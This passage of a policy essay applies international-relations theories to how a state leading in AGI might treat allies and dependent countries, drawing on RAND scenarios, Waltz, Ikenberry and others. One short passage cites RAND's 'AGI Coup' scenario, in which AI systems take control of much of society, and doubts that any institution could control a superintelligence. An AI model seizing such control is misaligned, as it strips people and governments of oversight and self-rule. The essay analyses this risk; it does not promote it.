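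Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its democratic allies to lead by about two years and to use that lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. Once China could see that it had lost, they would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. He bases this offer on nuclear policy, under which countries received help with civilian nuclear power in return for not building weapons.

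A state that enforced such rules everywhere would be a hegemon, but other states could still set their own taxes and choose their own allies. However, they could not hold the leader to its promise. Aschenbrenner himself writes that it will be hard for anyone to resist "the terrible temptation" to use this much power, and hopes that the American constitutional tradition will help. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than he suggests, because the United States negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with the Soviet Union, which had thousands of nuclear weapons of its own, rather than imposing it alone.

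In *After Victory* (2001), Ikenberry tried to explain why a dominant state would keep its promises. He argued that the winners of great wars often bind themselves with rules and institutions because other states then obey more willingly, with less need for coercion, and the rules still benefit the leader after its advantage fades. An AGI leader that followed this logic might guarantee access by treaty and let its partners vote on whether to cut anyone off.

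Waltz thought institutions were mostly tools of the states that created them. When the Bretton Woods monetary system stopped serving American interests, Washington abandoned its central commitment in 1971. He saw NATO after the Cold War as a way for America to prolong its "grip" on European foreign and military policy, and noted that American officials warned Europeans in 1991 against forming independent positions on defence. He may have underrated how much the Europeans wanted NATO, but his examples are a good reason not to rely on a treaty that the leading state can leave without losing much.

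A further problem for Ikenberry's theory is that AGI could remove the leading state's reasons for restraint. A state that expects to weaken has good reason to win goodwill while it is strong. The leader would lose that reason if its lead kept growing, and it would need its allies' consent less if AGI could replace what it buys from them.

Two of RAND's scenarios show how much other countries' position depends on whether the United States needs them. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", the United States can't control the chip supply chain without its allies, so it works with them and they share in the benefits. In "The New '90s", the American government controls AI development directly and needs other countries far less. They are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in applying it, and Washington decides who has access. America's allies would be in a much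 worse position in the second scenario even if Americans were just as kind. Pavel and his co-authors don't explore what Washington would ask for in return for access, though that would largely determine whether the allies became clients.

### Subordination that nobody planned

The theories so far concern what a leader would want, but dependency theorists argued that a country can become subordinate through ordinary trade. Around 1950 the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch observed that when industrial countries became more productive, their workers and firms kept much of the gain as higher wages and profits. When farms and mines in poorer countries became more productive, competition pushed down the prices of their products, so foreign buyers got much of the benefit, and over the years a ton of coffee bought fewer machines.

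AGI would fit this pattern if a few companies sold it and bought their minerals from dozens of competing countries, but would reverse it if AI suppliers competed fiercely while copper remained scarce.

Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto, in *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969), also looked for causes of dependence inside the dependent country. Local business owners and officials who profit from foreign investment will defend it, much as Hirschman expected of people who live off trade, and the economy may grow quite fast while it remains dependent. A Brazilian bank that had rebuilt itself around an American AGI might lobby against a tax on foreign AI before the US government even knew of the proposal. Brazil's policy would then suit the United States, but it would be hard to say that the United States had steered it.

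South Korea and Taiwan are the usual counterexamples to dependency theory. Both traded heavily with rich countries and relied on American protection, yet they became rich and now have some leverage over American AI companies. Their success shows that a subordinate position in trade need not be permanent. It doesn't entirely refute the theory, since South Korea restricted foreign ownership and insisted on learning foreign technology, much as some dependency theorists would have advised.

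Späth (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI in *The Great AI Game*. He thinks only the United States and China could realistically control every layer of the technology, so other states must choose between forms of "managed dependency". He thinks these states can still diversify their suppliers and negotiate terms, so he doesn't infer that they must obey.

In *States and Markets* (1988), the British scholar Susan Strange distinguished the power to make somebody do something from a subtler kind, structural power, which shapes the choices open to them. She located structural power in security, production, finance and knowledge, and AGI might affect all four. Suppose a Dutch engineer asks an American model to help design a machine for a Chinese customer, and the model refuses because American rules require it to. The machine doesn't get built, even without a threat from Washington or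 a decision by the Dutch government.

Claims about structural power are hard to test, because almost any advantage can count as an example of it. Such power may also be hard to use. The spread of English has shaped what people worldwide read and where they study, but the American government can't use English to make France cut a tariff. AGI would be easier to use this way than a language, because its owner could change what it does for particular customers.

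### What would count as winning?

What American officials hope to win in a race with China affects how they would treat other countries. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (2025) distinguishes three ideas of victory that compete within both the American and Chinese governments.

If AI is mainly a weapon, the leader should guard it closely and share it only with a few trusted partners. Other countries would have to choose a patron, make themselves indispensable to it and prove they could keep secrets. If AI is more like oil, the leader should sell as much as possible, and any country with enough money could buy it. Leicht thinks such a leader would rarely cut off supply entirely. In the third scenario, the leader uses access to AI to build a sphere of influence, making exclusive deals that trade AI for resources or manufacturing capacity.

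The third strategy comes closest to making clients. Leicht sees it in the Biden administration's proposed limits on chip exports, but he saw the commercial strategy in Trump's action plan of July 2025. The State Department's draft letter of August 2026, which told countries to choose a side, looks more like the third strategy again. If US strategy can change this much in little more than a year, a country signing a ten-year contract for AGI can't assume that the strategy behind it will last.

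Leicht also thinks the choice depends partly on technology, since a leading state would gain more from restricting access if the best AI were worth much more than the next best and American chips were scarce. He expects middle powers to have the hardest time if the United States withholds the best AI while China sells a cheaper kind, because they might choose China's and later find that they needed the best.

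Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, doubts that either the United States or China will win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American firms would stay ahead in the most advanced AI services, helped by their advantage in compute, while Chinese firms would spread cheaper models abroad and put AI into machines and factories. In the earlier *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Jim Mitre counted at least five races, including one to shape the technology that other countries use.

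Other countries would not necessarily be better off with two leaders than with one. Waltz points out that when France left NATO's military command and China broke with the Soviet Union, the balance between the superpowers hardly changed, because each was strong enough to withstand the loss of an ally. By analogy, a middle power in Kahl's world might be free to leave the American camp but gain little by threatening to.

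This perspective is mostly missing from RAND's scenarios, because Pavel and his co-authors classify outcomes by whether the United States or its adversaries gain. They mention that both could gain at the expense of all other countries, but they group this possibility with the other outcomes. It deserves more attention. In their "Cold War 2" scenario, Washington and Beijing reach rough parity in AGI, and each tries to lock other countries into using its version.

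One set of recommendations can also draw on several theories. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that building AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant, because the government would still have to turn the technology into wealth and influence. It advises Washington to study when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China builds it first. It also recommends offering other countries AGI without "unnecessary constraints" on their sovereign choices. The first two recommendations fit Mearsheimer's theory, and the third fits Ikenberry's.

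### Who would act for the leading nation?

Most of these theories assume that a state has a single set of aims. But in the United States, private companies build AI, and they sometimes disagree with the government about how to use it. Segal describes one such dispute, over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands, and the Pentagon punished the company by designating it a supply chain risk, even while its Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. Segal thinks the question of who should govern AI is still open, and warns that politicising the relationship between the government and these companies would make foreign partners trust American technology less.

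Strange argued in *The Retreat of the State* (1996) that power was moving from governments to markets. Waltz replied that firms from the strongest states still hold the largest market shares, and quoted Strange's own remark that Washington decides Mexico's fate more than Wall Street does. The June order supports Waltz in this case, because Anthropic looked like an independent supplier to its British customers only until a cabinet secretary sent it a letter.

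The companies may not want to be neutral suppliers. *Keep the Future Human* argues that companies and governments both seek the power to decide who gets access to AGI, and that each believes it would be a responsible owner. It also doubts that any human institution could reliably control a superintelligence. If that is right, the result might resemble RAND's "AGI Coup" scenario, in which AI systems gain control over much of society and the country that built them loses its independence along with everyone else.

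Commercial interests would probably encourage other countries to rely on the leading state's AI but discourage the state from using that reliance as a weapon. Waltz observes that American arms makers lobbied for NATO's expansion because new members would have to buy modern weapons. AI companies have a similar reason to want foreign governments as customers, and to lobby against cutting them off. Their lobbying might protect a large market such as Germany in a quarrel about taxes, but it would do much less for a country that bought little.

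Voters would have little reason to object to pressure that fell only on foreigners. A government's own procedures may slow it down more, at least in ordinary times. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe exercises they ran on how the US government might respond to AGI. Participants who thought the first country would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. Domestic checks may therefore restrain a government least when its officials think the stakes are highest.

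Democratic values could restrain a leading state, but they could also give it a reason to interfere. Waltz quotes a Reagan administration official who said that the United States had no right to subvert a democracy but did have "the right against an undemocratic one". Waltz adds that the American record in Central America shows little self-restraint. American values would probably do more to protect Canada, which is a democracy, than to protect Cuba.

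AGI might also make a government less dependent on its own people. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to worry about coups or rebellions. An elected government would still face courts and elections, but fewer people could refuse its orders if machines did the work of its soldiers and officials.

### Observations that would separate the theories

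Many kinds of behaviour fit several theories. Under any of them, for example, a leader might sell AGI cheaply to its allies, whether out of generosity, to win customers or to make the allies dependent. Choices that require the leader to give something up would be more useful evidence.

| Observation | Theory it would favour |
|---|---|
| The leader gives allies working copies of its AGI that it can't switch off | Ikenberry's self-binding leader |
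| It tightens its terms for allies once its main rival has fallen far behind | Offensive realism, or Waltz's view of institutions |
| Other countries pay for worse AI to avoid relying on the leader | Balance-of-power theory |
| It supplies shared protection, such as software repairs, even to countries that refuse its terms | Kindleberger's version of hegemonic stability |
| Countries that have never been threatened stop proposing laws that local users of its AGI oppose | Dependency theory |
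| Foreign firms follow its rules because the available models allow nothing else | Strange's structural power |

The second observation is probably the most informative. A leading state facing a strong rival has to treat its allies reasonably well whatever its motives, so American behaviour while China is only months behind is weak evidence of what Washington would do with a lead of several years. Waltz thought a constant threat kept American policy steady, and that the policy became capricious without one.

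The events of 2026 give only modest support to any theory. When Washington first cut off Anthropic's models, it treated Britain no better than China, which Ikenberry's theory would not predict. It restored access within three weeks and discussed special arrangements for trusted partners, which fits his theory better. European governments talked about building alternatives, as Waltz would predict, but such talk is weak evidence. Waltz had heard Europeans promise greater military independence after the 1991 Gulf War, with few results. European budgets for computing over the next few years will be better evidence.
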